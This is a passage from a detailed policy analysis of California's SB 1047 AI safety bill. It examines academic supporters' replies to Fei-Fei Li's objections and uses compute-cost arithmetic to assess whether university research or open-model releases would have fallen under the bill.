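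Their point about location is a good answer to predictions that large developers would leave. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, told Newsom in another of the messages that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. If the professors were right about the bill's reach, a company that moved its offices would have kept the same duties as long as it did business in the state. A founder might still leave because he expected more laws to follow.

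Only one of the five reasons, public confidence, suggests that the bill would have helped AI companies. The other four suggest at most that it would have done them little harm. Senator Scott Wiener had made the same argument about confidence when he introduced the bill in February. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that people must trust a new technology before they will adopt it widely. According to TIME, polls suggested that most Californians supported the bill, but that does not show they would have used AI more once it became law. The professors cited no example of a safety law that had increased the use of a technology, though they did credit government and industry with making aircraft and drugs safe.

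Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell would have preferred federal rules "in a perfect world". But Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had recently ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They concluded that the states had to act and pointed to California's record on green energy and consumer privacy. They also strongly endorsed the bill's protections for whistleblowers, which have no obvious downside for research.

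The professors did not mention universities, students or open models. Li's op-ed had come out only the day before, so they may not have seen it, but opponents had been raising the open-source objection since earlier drafts of the bill.

Other supporters were less dismissive of the innovation objections. Herbert Lin (2024), a senior research scholar at Stanford, called them "not frivolous" in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* and thought they would very likely justify further amendments. He still wanted Newsom to sign, because he thought opponents would have little reason to negotiate once a veto had given them what they wanted, but every reason to help fix an imperfect law in force. Someone could accept this argument about bargaining while agreeing with much of what Li said about the bill's faults. Lin did not discuss the risk that the legislature would leave those faults in place.

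### Two replies to Li

In his reply to Li in *Fortune* on 15 August, Bengio hoped that "additional key amendments" would meet some of the industry's concerns, so he seems to have expected changes to the bill. A note below the op-ed disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it. TIME reported that Li's new startup, valued at $1 billion, had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill.

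Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of an AI company that Uber bought, also wrote Li an open letter. He quoted the four professors, so he wrote it after 7 August. He was often more specific than Bengio about what the bill said.

Li had argued that no developer could predict every use of a model. Bengio replied that society already regulates potentially dangerous products, such as cars, electrical appliances and buildings. That defends safety regulation in general, which Li had not rejected. Marcus answered her point directly, writing that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to take "reasonable safeguards" against critical harms such as mass casualties and large-scale cyberattacks. He was right about the harms. If he was writing before the August amendments, he understated the standard, since developers still had to give reasonable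 assurance.

Both men used the $100 million threshold to answer her claim that the bill would hurt "little tech". Marcus added that companies able to spend that much on training were presumably worth billions.

Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, but in the next paragraph he wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". He probably meant that companies would do the assessment and then have to answer for it. The bill did include checks on companies, such as outside audits and lawsuits by the Attorney General.

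Bengio wrote that the "kill switch" requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, and that the legislature had designed this exception for open-source developers. Marcus read the latest version the same way. Both were probably right, though the July text was less clear than they suggested. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited the words "controlled by the developer" and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning as evidence that he had listened to the open-source community.

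Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not regard it as good in all circumstances. He wrote that complying with the bill would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model.

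The example shows why an open release is hard to undo, but it is a poor example of what SB 1047 would have prevented, because the bill's critical harms did not include generating such images. Bengio also did not respond to Li's complaint that the bill ignored deepfakes.

He also argued that a democratic process should decide how much risk from open models is acceptable, rather than whichever company is "most reckless or overconfident". Under the bill, elected lawmakers would have set the standard, but each company would have applied it to its own models.

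Bengio agreed "deeply" with Li's call for a moonshot mentality, and added that a moonshot needed rigorous safety protocols. They may have agreed on less than this suggests, since Li wanted the country to invest in AI education and public-sector research, and Bengio did not mention public money. He also wrote that "like Dr. Li" he would prefer federal safety regulation. Li had asked for uniform rules and worried about the bill's effects on the rest of the country, which may imply a preference for federal law. But she did not state one in the op-ed, and she offered to help with a different state bill.

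### Students, universities and CalCompute

Bengio left most of Li's argument about universities unanswered. She had asked how universities could train the next generation of researchers without access to suitable models and data, and he did not mention students. He said the threshold would protect "startups or smaller companies", but did not mention universities. He also did not respond to her prediction that universities would cross the threshold if the government gave them enough money. His only claim about research was that the bill would encourage work on AI safety. As a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, a large AI research institute in Quebec, he was well placed to say how much his colleagues depended on open models.

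Bengio indirectly answered part of the argument. Li expected the kill switch to reduce the supply of open models, but her stated reason no longer held if the shutdown duty did not apply to downloaded copies. A company might still keep its weights private because it would remain responsible for modified copies, and Bengio's own remark about compliance made that easier to believe.

Marcus repeated Li's claim that the bill would hurt "academia and little tech", but answered only the part about little tech. He had already addressed academia in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, where he wrote that the $100 million threshold exempted "all or nearly all academic research" from the most stringent rules. Li conceded that this was true of the academic models of 2024. Neither Marcus nor Bengio gave her a reason to think that university researchers would still be able to get the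 large models they wanted to study.

Marcus also complained, fairly, that Li's op-ed offered no concrete way of dealing with mass casualties or large cyberattacks, the harms the bill was about.

The four professors' letter, Bengio's op-ed, Marcus's letter to Li and the later letter to Newsom do not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster, although it would have been the most direct reply to Li's complaint about computing in universities. In February, Senator Scott Wiener's office had promoted it as a way for researchers, startups and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems. The campaign website that hosted both academic letters also advertised it, on a page headed *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, as a cluster "to support academic research on AI". The academics may have left it out because the bill only arranged for a plan and did not guarantee any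 money, or because they thought it had little to do with safety.

### Liability and safety research

The longest of the academic texts came in early September, after the legislature had passed the final version. The signatories of the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* told Newsom that they held differing views about the bill and the risks, but all thought he should sign it. They began by explaining when a developer could have to pay damages. All four of these conditions had to hold:

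1. The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million in damage or an equally grave harm, in one of the ways the bill specified.
2. Training it had cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 FLOP, which was more than for any existing model.
3. Someone could not have caused the same harm with a search engine, a weak AI model or publicly available information.
4. The developer had failed to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of such an outcome.

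This is a good summary of the case that most worried the legislature, but it makes the bill look narrower than it was. It leaves out developers who extensively fine-tuned a covered model. More importantly, the Attorney General could seek a penalty or an injunction without a disaster on that scale. For example, a developer that neglected security might have faced a penalty if thieves stole a model's weights as a result, even if nobody died.

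The signatories argued that liability would increase safety research. The bill told developers to take reasonable care without prescribing how to test a model or which safeguards to use. A developer who wanted to show in court that it had been careful would need to keep up with the best available methods, so it would have a reason to pay for better ones. Neil Chilson had predicted that the same standard would have the opposite effect, because he thought copying everyone else would be the safest legal strategy. The signatories' prediction is more plausible when a new method is clearly better than common practice. Chilson's is more plausible when nobody can yet tell whether it is better, which was true of many methods for testing dangerous capabilities in 2024.

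They also disagreed with opponents who wanted the science to mature before the law required any evaluations. They argued that developers were already doing such evaluations, and quoted commitments that companies had made at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, check whether their models had crossed them, and in extreme cases not develop or release a model at all. These commitments show that companies thought the tests worth running, but not that the tests gave accurate results, which the University of California researchers doubted.

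The signatories also argued that liability could deter a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high. This does not follow, because a developer might also fear legal costs or a court wrongly finding it careless.

A developer might also gain too little from releasing a model to accept even a small legal risk, especially if the model is open-weight, because most of the benefits then go to other people. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would earn the developer $5 million, bring universities and startups $100 million in benefits, and cause $20 million in expected harm to strangers. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would keep the weights private, although publishing them would leave society $85 million better off. The reasonable-care standard reduces this problem, because a developer that had taken enough care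 would owe nothing, and courts can consider an activity's benefits when they decide whether its risks are unreasonable. But the problem remains for a developer that cannot predict how a court will rule.

### University of California researchers on both sides

Of the 81 people who signed the letter to Newsom, 30 gave a University of California affiliation: 28 at Berkeley, one at Santa Cruz and one at San Diego. Five were professors, six were research staff or fellows, four were postdoctoral researchers and 15 were doctoral students. Four of the professors were at Berkeley: Stuart Russell, the statistician Bin Yu, Hany Farid and AnnaLee Saxenian. The fifth was Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at Santa Cruz and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill. Another five signatories were from Stanford, Li's university, and four of them were doctoral students.

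Eight people affiliated with the University of California, four of them at Berkeley, signed the *Open Letter* asking for a veto. The August statement against the bill had signatories from seven campuses. In a passage that CalChamber quoted, they predicted "broad negative consequences" in return for "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". Among Berkeley's computer science professors, Russell asked Newsom to sign the bill, while Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia asked him to veto it.

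The lists show that neither side could claim to speak for the university's AI researchers. The supporting signatories made no such claim and noted that they had signed in a personal capacity. The lists cannot show which view was more common at the university, because people chose whether to sign and the support was heavily concentrated on one campus. Russell directed a research centre on AI safety there, and its executive director also signed.

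### Would fewer open releases be a bad thing?

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, addressed to Newsom, also contains the supporters' most direct answer on open models. Many of the signatories worked with open-weight models every day, and they agreed that such models made some kinds of research easier. They also expected liability to discourage developers from releasing a model openly where the risks were "real and unreasonable". They compared this with other fields, where researchers sometimes decide that some research is too dangerous to do.

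This narrows the disagreement with Li considerably, since both sides thought the bill could reduce open releases. The signatories expected it to do so mainly where a release would be dangerous, while Li expected it to devastate the open-source community. Who was closer to the truth depends on how well developers and courts could tell dangerous models from safe ones, and on what developers would do when unsure.

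The signatories acknowledged that companies would still make release decisions alone, but wrote that the companies would have to answer for the results. They also replied to people who, like Andrew Ng, wanted the law to regulate applications. They asked what the application would be if a criminal with no regard for the law used a model to cause massive damage.

*In Support of SB 1047*, by Scott Aaronson, was blunter about open releases. Aaronson, a computer science professor, had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Two commenters on his blog, Nick Moran and Aaron Roth, had pointed out that the original developer would remain responsible for copies that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. They doubted that anyone could test for everything those people might do. Moran added that the bill put no spending limit on other kinds of modification, such as combining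 the model with new software. He thought this effectively outlawed releasing the weights of a covered model.

Aaronson answered with a hypothetical case in which a developer's own tests show that its model can help someone start a pandemic. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day's computing and publishes the result, and a third uses it to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the developer and the second person were both guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wrote that if liability stopped the developer from publishing in such a case, that was "the intended effect". The bill would have lost its purpose if developers were not responsible for modified copies, because people had already found it trivial to strip safeguards from open models.

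He makes a strong case for holding responsible a developer who knows about the danger before publishing, but Moran was asking about one who does not. Such a developer may have tested the model carefully and still be unable to guess what strangers will add to it. The final bill required only reasonable care, so it probably did not demand the impossible. Courts would have decided how much testing was reasonable, and a cautious company might not have wanted to be the first to have its testing judged.

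In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, published in *The Nation* on 30 August, Lessig (2024) made the most optimistic argument about open models. He described the amended text, including the reasonable-care standard and the $10 million floor. He was replying to members of Congress who had raised many of the same objections as Li, and he agreed with them that universities and smaller organisations build on openly released models.

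Lessig denied that the bill made developers liable just because someone else misused their technology. He wrote that it required reasonable care against unreasonable risks, and that he could not think of another industry allowed to ignore such risks. Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work. Open-source programmers have traditionally used licences to disclaim liability for economic harm. He thought this made sense for ordinary losses but saw no good reason to extend it to critical harms. He also wrote that rejecting the bill because it ignored misinformation and deepfakes would be like rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods.

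Lessig compared the shutdown requirement to circuit breakers in an electrical grid to explain why the bill would help open models. A company that builds a product on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself face a lawsuit when the model causes harm. If someone can stop the model before the harm spreads, the company runs less risk, so it should be more willing to use the model. Lessig concluded that a shutdown capability could make an open model more valuable to such businesses.

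This conflicts with his previous point that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled. Once a company downloaded an open model and ran it on its own machines, the developer no longer controlled that copy and did not have to be able to shut it down. The company therefore had no reason to fear a kill switch, but the bill did not give it a circuit breaker either. It could switch off its own copy, but it could do that without the bill. The circuit breaker comparison works better for models that customers use through the developer's servers, and most of those models are closed.

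Lessig's argument would be stronger if it did not rely on the shutdown duty. The bill would have made developers test covered models and add reasonable safeguards before releasing them. A startup building on such a model might have had less to fear from hidden dangers and found it easier to win customers and get insurance. Whether that benefit would have outweighed the loss of some releases depends on how developers and their customers behave, and Lessig offered no evidence on this.

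He overstated when he wrote that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models. The official digest of *SB 1047* lists a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban restricts access, though narrowly and in a way many people would support. The campaign website was more careful. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which describes an earlier draft, told developers they could open-source a covered model if they had tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked the most hazardous capabilities.

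### What kinds of claim the supporters made

The supporters cited more evidence than the opponents did for what companies had already promised to do. Much like the opponents, they based their forecasts on analogies and reasoning about incentives.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Made by | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's text | The bill applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train | Bengio and colleagues; Bengio | None named |
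| Bill's text | The bill applies wherever a developer has its headquarters | Bengio and colleagues | None named |
| Bill's text | Developers need to be able to shut down only models they control | Bengio; Marcus; Lessig | Lessig quoted the words "controlled by"; the others quoted nothing |
| Bill's text | Developers owe damages only if four conditions all hold | *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* | None beyond a summary of the bill |
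| Bill's text | The bill does not restrict access to models | Lessig | A paraphrase of the duty to write safety protocols |
| Empirical | Large developers have already promised many of the same measures | Bengio and colleagues; Bengio; Marcus; *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* | Commitments made at the White House and in Seoul, which the letter to Newsom quoted in part |
| Empirical | European and Chinese rules are stricter | Bengio and colleagues | None named |
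| Empirical | The public is losing confidence in AI | Bengio and colleagues | None named |
| Empirical | Fine-tuning easily removes an open model's safeguards | Aaronson | An appeal to experience, with no study named |
| Forecast | The bill will not hamper innovation or drive startups away | Bengio and colleagues | The five reasons in their letter |
| Forecast | Safety checks will raise public confidence in AI | Bengio and colleagues; Bengio | None named |
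| Forecast | Liability will encourage safety research | *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* | Reasoning about incentives |
| Forecast | Developers will withhold some dangerous open models | *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*; Aaronson | Reasoning about incentives; a hypothetical pandemic |
| Forecast | A shutdown capability will make open models more attractive to businesses | Lessig | The circuit-breaker analogy |
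| Forecast | Opponents will help to improve an imperfect law but not to replace a vetoed one | Lin | Reasoning about incentives |
| Value judgement | Careless developers, and not their victims, should bear the cost of severe harm | *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*; Lessig | Existing negligence law and comparisons with other industries |
| Value judgement | A democratic process should decide how much risk from open models is acceptable | Bengio | None |

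## Would university research have fallen under the bill?

Li accepted that universities' models were below the threshold in 2024, so the dispute was about what would happen later. According to the campaign website's page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the requirements applied only to "an extremely small set of AI developers". Li predicted that academia "would fall under SB-1047's regulation" if the country shifted AI investment towards the public sector. Both could be right, since an extremely small set of developers might still include a rich university. Deciding between them requires calculating what a covered model costs and finding evidence of how much computing power universities have. The bill might also have hurt universities indirectly by reducing the supply of open-weight models, but that is a separate question.

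### What a covered model costs

Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. Suppose also that training achieves 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Then:

- one chip performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour;
- 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours;
- those chip-hours cost $100 million if the price is about $1.44 an hour;
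- a university cluster of 300 such chips would need about 26 years, with nobody else using it.

If utilisation were 30 percent instead of 40, the same model would take 93 million chip-hours, and the cost would reach $100 million at only $1.08 an hour. A university group without specialist engineers would probably fall short of 40 percent. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed the training of several models on hardware that academics commonly use. For one family of language models, they found that estimates assuming full use of the chips were too optimistic by a factor of six when researchers trained with default settings.

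The bill covered a model only if it passed both thresholds, so which models it covered would have changed with the price of computing. The table uses the same assumption of 40 percent utilisation.

| Average cloud price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Covered just above 10^26 FLOP? | Computing above which a model is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | Yes | 10^26 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | Yes | 10^26 FLOP |
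| $1.44 | $100 million | Borderline | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | No | 1.4×10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | No | 2.9×10^26 FLOP |

Cheaper computing would therefore have taken a 10^26 model out of scope. Li's "or" seriously weakens her argument here, because it implies that every fall in the price of computing would have brought the 10^26 threshold closer to a university's budget. Under the actual rule, a university would have had to use $100 million of computing to be covered, however cheap each operation became. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quotes the July text, which already required both conditions, so Li was not describing an older draft.

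The legal news site Inside Global Tech noted that the Government Operations Agency could not change the dollar figure, which was indexed to inflation. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. If so, the agency could have excluded more models by raising the computing threshold, but lowering it would not have covered any more, because the dollar condition would already have been stricter.

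The Assembly committee saw the cost threshold as a possible gap. Its June analysis, *SB 1047*, concluded that the legislature might have to change the threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and widely capable of critical harm. The rule that protected universities could therefore also have exempted some dangerous models.

The cost condition was less protective than it looks, though, because the bill counted computing at average cloud prices, whatever the developer had paid. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that a machine with eight A100 chips, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At that ratio, a training run valued at $100 million might use about $31 million worth of a university's own hardware, not counting electricity and staff. Donated computing would also have counted at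 the full market price.

The same figures suggest that 10^26 FLOP cost far more than $100 million on A100s in 2024. Khandelwal and colleagues put the A100's speed at 310 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the job would take about 224 million chip-hours and cost around $415 million at Amazon's reserved price. Newer chips and cheaper suppliers would reduce this, but the price had to fall a long way before a model could exceed the compute threshold and still cost less than $100 million.

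### How much computing academics have

The best-known survey is by Khandelwal and colleagues, who received answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60 percent of the respondents were doctoral students. The sample is small and was recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it may not represent academia as a whole. The answers cover what one person could use for one project, and a department's total would be larger.

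A typical respondent could use four graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100 GPUs, and 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One professor at an American liberal arts college said the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer GPUs.

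Most respondents were also doing work very different from training a covered model. Between 70 and 80 percent used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. Only 17 percent reported training a model with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch.

The survey was meant to show that academics could do more than they thought, and the benchmark results support this for small models. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that, with better settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, using less than half the computing time. Even a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take only 6,144 chip-hours (eight H100s for 32 days), about one eleven-thousandth of what the worked example requires for a covered model.

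Newer evidence comes mostly from published papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks, used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46, with a standard deviation of 933, so a few papers must have used very large numbers. The median is a better guide to ordinary research, though the papers came from companies as well as universities.

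*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Among papers that reported a number of GPUs, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025, while the share using three to eight rose. In 2025, 11.7 percent used nine or more, and papers with industry authors tended to report greater capacity. These figures show that the computing behind published research has grown, but nine GPUs are far fewer than the thousands a covered model would require.

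Published papers are limited evidence here because they cover the experiments researchers could afford, not the large ones they gave up on. GPU counts also don't show how long a project used the GPUs. Neither weakness matters much for the narrower question of whether academics were close to the threshold, because they were so far below it.

Institutional data lead to the same conclusion. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reported an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, with A100s making up most of the hardware. If an institution with 1,000 users had 355 A100s and gave them all to one project, that project would still need about 72 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

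One exception in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues was a planned national system for Swiss universities. A Swiss respondent mentioned it, and the researchers established that it would have 10,000 H100s. The table compares it with more ordinary resources, again at 40 percent utilisation.

| Resource | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Four H100-speed chips, the typical number in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues | About 2,000 years |
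| 355 A100s, from *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* | About 72 years |
| 300 H100-speed chips, the university cluster in the worked example | About 26 years |
| 10,000 H100s, the planned Swiss national system | About nine and a half months |
| 100,000 H100-speed chips | About 29 days |

A single project could have reached the computing threshold on the Swiss system within a year, but only by taking over machines meant for all the country's universities. So Li was right that public investment could, in principle, put academics in the same range as the companies, though the investment would have to be on a national scale.

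### The distance from the frontier

Universities were spending far less than companies on training AI models at the time. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report from the institute that Li co-directed, estimated in 2024 that the computing used for training had cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Neither figure includes salaries.

According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power required for a model to be covered by the bill. If that was about right for Gemini Ultra, the model would have met the cost threshold but not the computing threshold, so it would not have been covered. The supporters' claim was therefore stronger than it needed to be in 2024, since even some of the largest developers had probably not yet trained a covered model.

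That would soon have changed for the companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, the largest models would grow from the committee's estimate of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024 to about 5×10^26 by October 2026. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the computing for one such model would cost about $500 million, while running four chips for a month would cost about $4,200. The $500 million figure is projected from a general trend, not measured for any particular model, and prices may differ.

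The same paper cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024 and academia produced none. This is useful evidence for the supporters because "notable" is a looser category than "covered". If no university was producing even notable models, it is unlikely that many were about to produce some of the most expensive models in the world. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relies on the 2024 survey for what an academic can typically use, which makes the survey's small sample more of a concern.

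### Computing clusters and discounts

A university might also have come under the bill if it ran a computing cluster large enough to trigger duties to check customers and shut down their work. Violating those duties could cost up to $50,000 the first time and up to $100,000 each time after that, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

The bill defined a cluster by its theoretical maximum speed, so its actual utilisation did not matter. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second would have taken about 100,000 of the chips in the worked example, over 300 times as many as in the 300-chip university cluster. The Swiss national system would have reached about a tenth of the threshold.

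The definition did not specify how precise the numbers should be when counting a chip's operations, and chips perform more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. If a court accepted a maximum twice as high for each chip, 50,000 chips would be enough to meet the definition. That might have mattered to a company near the boundary, but not to any of the academic systems described above.

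Even an operator above the threshold would have had to check only customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, not every student who logged in. A researcher who rented a few dozen chips from a large cloud company would therefore not have triggered these checks either.

Earlier versions of the bill contained a pricing rule that could have affected universities more directly. The draft that the Assembly committee analysed in June would have required operators of computing clusters and developers selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices. Cluster operators could still give free, discounted or preferential access to academic institutions, public bodies and noncommercial researchers. The committee's summary includes no such exception for developers, so it was less clear whether they could give researchers cheaper access to their models.

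The August amendments removed the pricing rule and its academic allowance. Universities lost nothing, because without a uniform price an operator needed no permission to offer them a discount. But a discount would not have kept a model outside the bill's scope. A university that trained a model using computing worth $120 million at market prices would have passed the cost threshold even if a cloud company had charged it nothing.

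### Whether public money would have changed the answer

Li's forecast was conditional. She argued that universities should have far more GPUs, so the fact that they had few in 2024 does not refute it. The forecast could have come true only if someone had given academics enough money and let one project spend at least $100 million of it on a single model.

The National AI Research Resource is a federal programme meant to give researchers shared access to computing, data and AI models. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later, using resources that federal agencies and companies contributed.

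The $2.6 billion had to cover data, staff and user support as well as computing. Even if all of it had gone to computing, it could have paid for at most 26 training runs at the $100 million threshold. The budget averaged about $430 million a year, so one covered model would have taken almost a quarter of an average year's funding. That would have been hard to justify to other applicants in a programme set up to widen access.

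*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, made up about 71 percent of users of national computing resources and received roughly three quarters of the computing time. More public money, including any such award, would probably have gone disproportionately to similar institutions. If any university had trained a covered model, it would most likely have been one of these, or a group of them working together.

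Buying the hardware would have been harder still. To reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, a university would have needed nearly 8,000 chips. Khandelwal and colleagues priced two H100s at $60,000, and at that price the chips would have cost nearly $240 million. A university could have avoided much of this cost by renting chips or using a shared national cluster, so the plausible cases all involve large outside funders.

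CalCompute could have become one of them, but it was never close to providing that much computing. SB 1047 called only for a plan and did not specify a number of chips. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, revived the proposal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* described a consortium that would create a public cluster for AI research and safety testing.

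According to a separate bill analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 provided for a framework to create the CalCompute cluster, and only "upon appropriation", meaning that lawmakers first had to vote money for it. The law by itself therefore gave university researchers no computing power. It left CalCompute roughly where SB 1047 had, as a plan without funding.

Li's forecast is plausible if it means that a few publicly funded projects might eventually have trained covered models. But she wrote that "academia" would fall under the bill, which is much less plausible. Giving 10,000 researchers $10,000 of computing each would cost as much as one training run at the threshold, but it would produce no covered models. A large public investment in AI research could have gone entirely to projects of that size or to one national model, and Li did not explain which she had in mind.

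Covering such a project may not have been a mistake. If the bill was justified because a sufficiently powerful model might help someone kill thousands of people, it should not matter whether Stanford or a company trained the model. A thief could steal the weights from either. But Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had also argued that companies had strong financial incentives to neglect safety, and that argument applies less to universities. That difference might have justified lighter rules on auditing or paperwork for universities, but not leaving their models unprotected against theft.

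### Public universities as "persons"

The bill defined a developer as a "person" that trained a covered model. Its definition of "person" included individuals, companies, corporations and associations, and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" suggests that everything earlier in the list was also nongovernmental. The University of California is a public institution, so it may have been outside the definition.

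The bill could also be read the opposite way, because the Regents, the university's governing body, are legally a corporation, and the list included corporations without saying that they had to be private. A court told to construe the bill liberally might also have been reluctant to exempt a dangerous model just because a public university had trained it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the bill as applying primarily to the private sector. That classification is only weak evidence for the narrower reading, since a court would have had to decide the question.

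Private universities such as Stanford and Caltech could not have made this argument, so Stanford might have had duties for a model that Berkeley could have trained without them. The same definition applied to cluster operators, so CalCompute might also have been exempt if the University of California had run it, even with 100,000 chips.

### Other ways a university could be covered

University research would have been more likely to fall under the bill through joint projects with companies, which already have the computing power, than through a university training a covered model alone. The details of the collaboration would have mattered because the bill put the main duties on whoever performed the training. If a professor advised a company that trained the model on its own machines, the company would normally have been the developer. If a university and a company planned and carried out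 the training together, they might have jointly counted as a developer under the words "group of persons acting in concert."

A university that only used or studied a company's covered model would not have become its developer. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted the company's liability under the bill to the university, including terms that did so in exchange for access to the company's products or services. This would have helped a university with less bargaining power than the company.

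Contract research might have brought universities smaller duties. The whistleblower rules applied to a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well as the developer, so a private university working under contract on a covered model might have had to let its employees report safety concerns to the state.

The bill had no general exemption for publicly funded training runs. It made an exception only where its safety duties would strictly conflict with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. A research grant would have qualified only if it counted as such a contract and its terms conflicted with those duties. Even then, the bill would have applied to any use of the model outside the contract. A private university that trained a covered model with federal money and later published its weights would probably have had to meet the ordinary requirements for the release.

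Training and "reasonable evaluation" did not trigger the second set of duties, so before release, researchers at such a university could have tested the model's abilities and looked for flaws. Using it to design proteins or analyse historical records would have been harder to describe as evaluation, and the university would first have had to meet those duties. A chief technology officer or a "more senior corporate officer" would also have had to sign the yearly statement of compliance, a requirement the drafters evidently wrote with companies in mind.

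Fine-tuning a covered model was the cheapest way for a university to fall under the bill. On the worked example's assumptions, reaching the threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP would have taken about 21 million chip-hours, or nearly eight years on a 300-chip cluster. The $10 million floor would have been the stricter condition only if chip time cost less than about 48 cents per chip-hour.

If the agency had later lowered the computing threshold far enough, a university could have become responsible for a new covered model by spending $10 million on fine-tuning an existing one. That is a tenth of the cost of training one from scratch, and a large grant or a company partnership might have paid for it. This example would have strengthened Li's case. *Guide to SB 1047* lists an amendment under which fine-tuning counted towards the threshold only if one developer did all of it. That should have protected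 separate laboratories that each modified a model slightly, but it might not have protected laboratories working together on the same model.

Ordinary academic fine-tuning was far below either figure. Running four chips for a week at $1.44 an hour each would cost less than $1,000. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's claim that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated this at roughly 200,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Researchers could therefore change a model's behaviour, and study the effect on its safeguards, with a tiny fraction of the computing that would have made them its developer.

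## Would the bill have reduced the supply of open models to researchers?

SB 1047 would probably have made companies more cautious about publishing the weights of their largest models, but university research would have lost much less than the opponents predicted. The largest open-weight model that Meta had released by August 2024 was well below the bill's threshold, and most academics worked with far smaller ones. The prediction depended on four steps:

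1. The bill makes a developer responsible for what other people do with published weights.
2. Companies avoid that responsibility by keeping their weights private.
3. Researchers cannot get comparable models elsewhere.
4. Their research suffers.

Li argued that the "kill switch" would shrink the supply of open models. Other opponents argued that responsibility for modified copies would shrink it, and the bill's wording supports their argument much better than hers.

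### What the "kill switch" covered

In June, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model and all its copies on machines "within the custody, control, or possession" of the original developer or anyone operating a large computing cluster. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, quoted this definition at the time. It did not cover a student running a model on her own computer. It might have covered her if she rented a machine from a large cloud company, which made the exception for standard open licences important. CalChamber complained to the Assembly committee that the exception was hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

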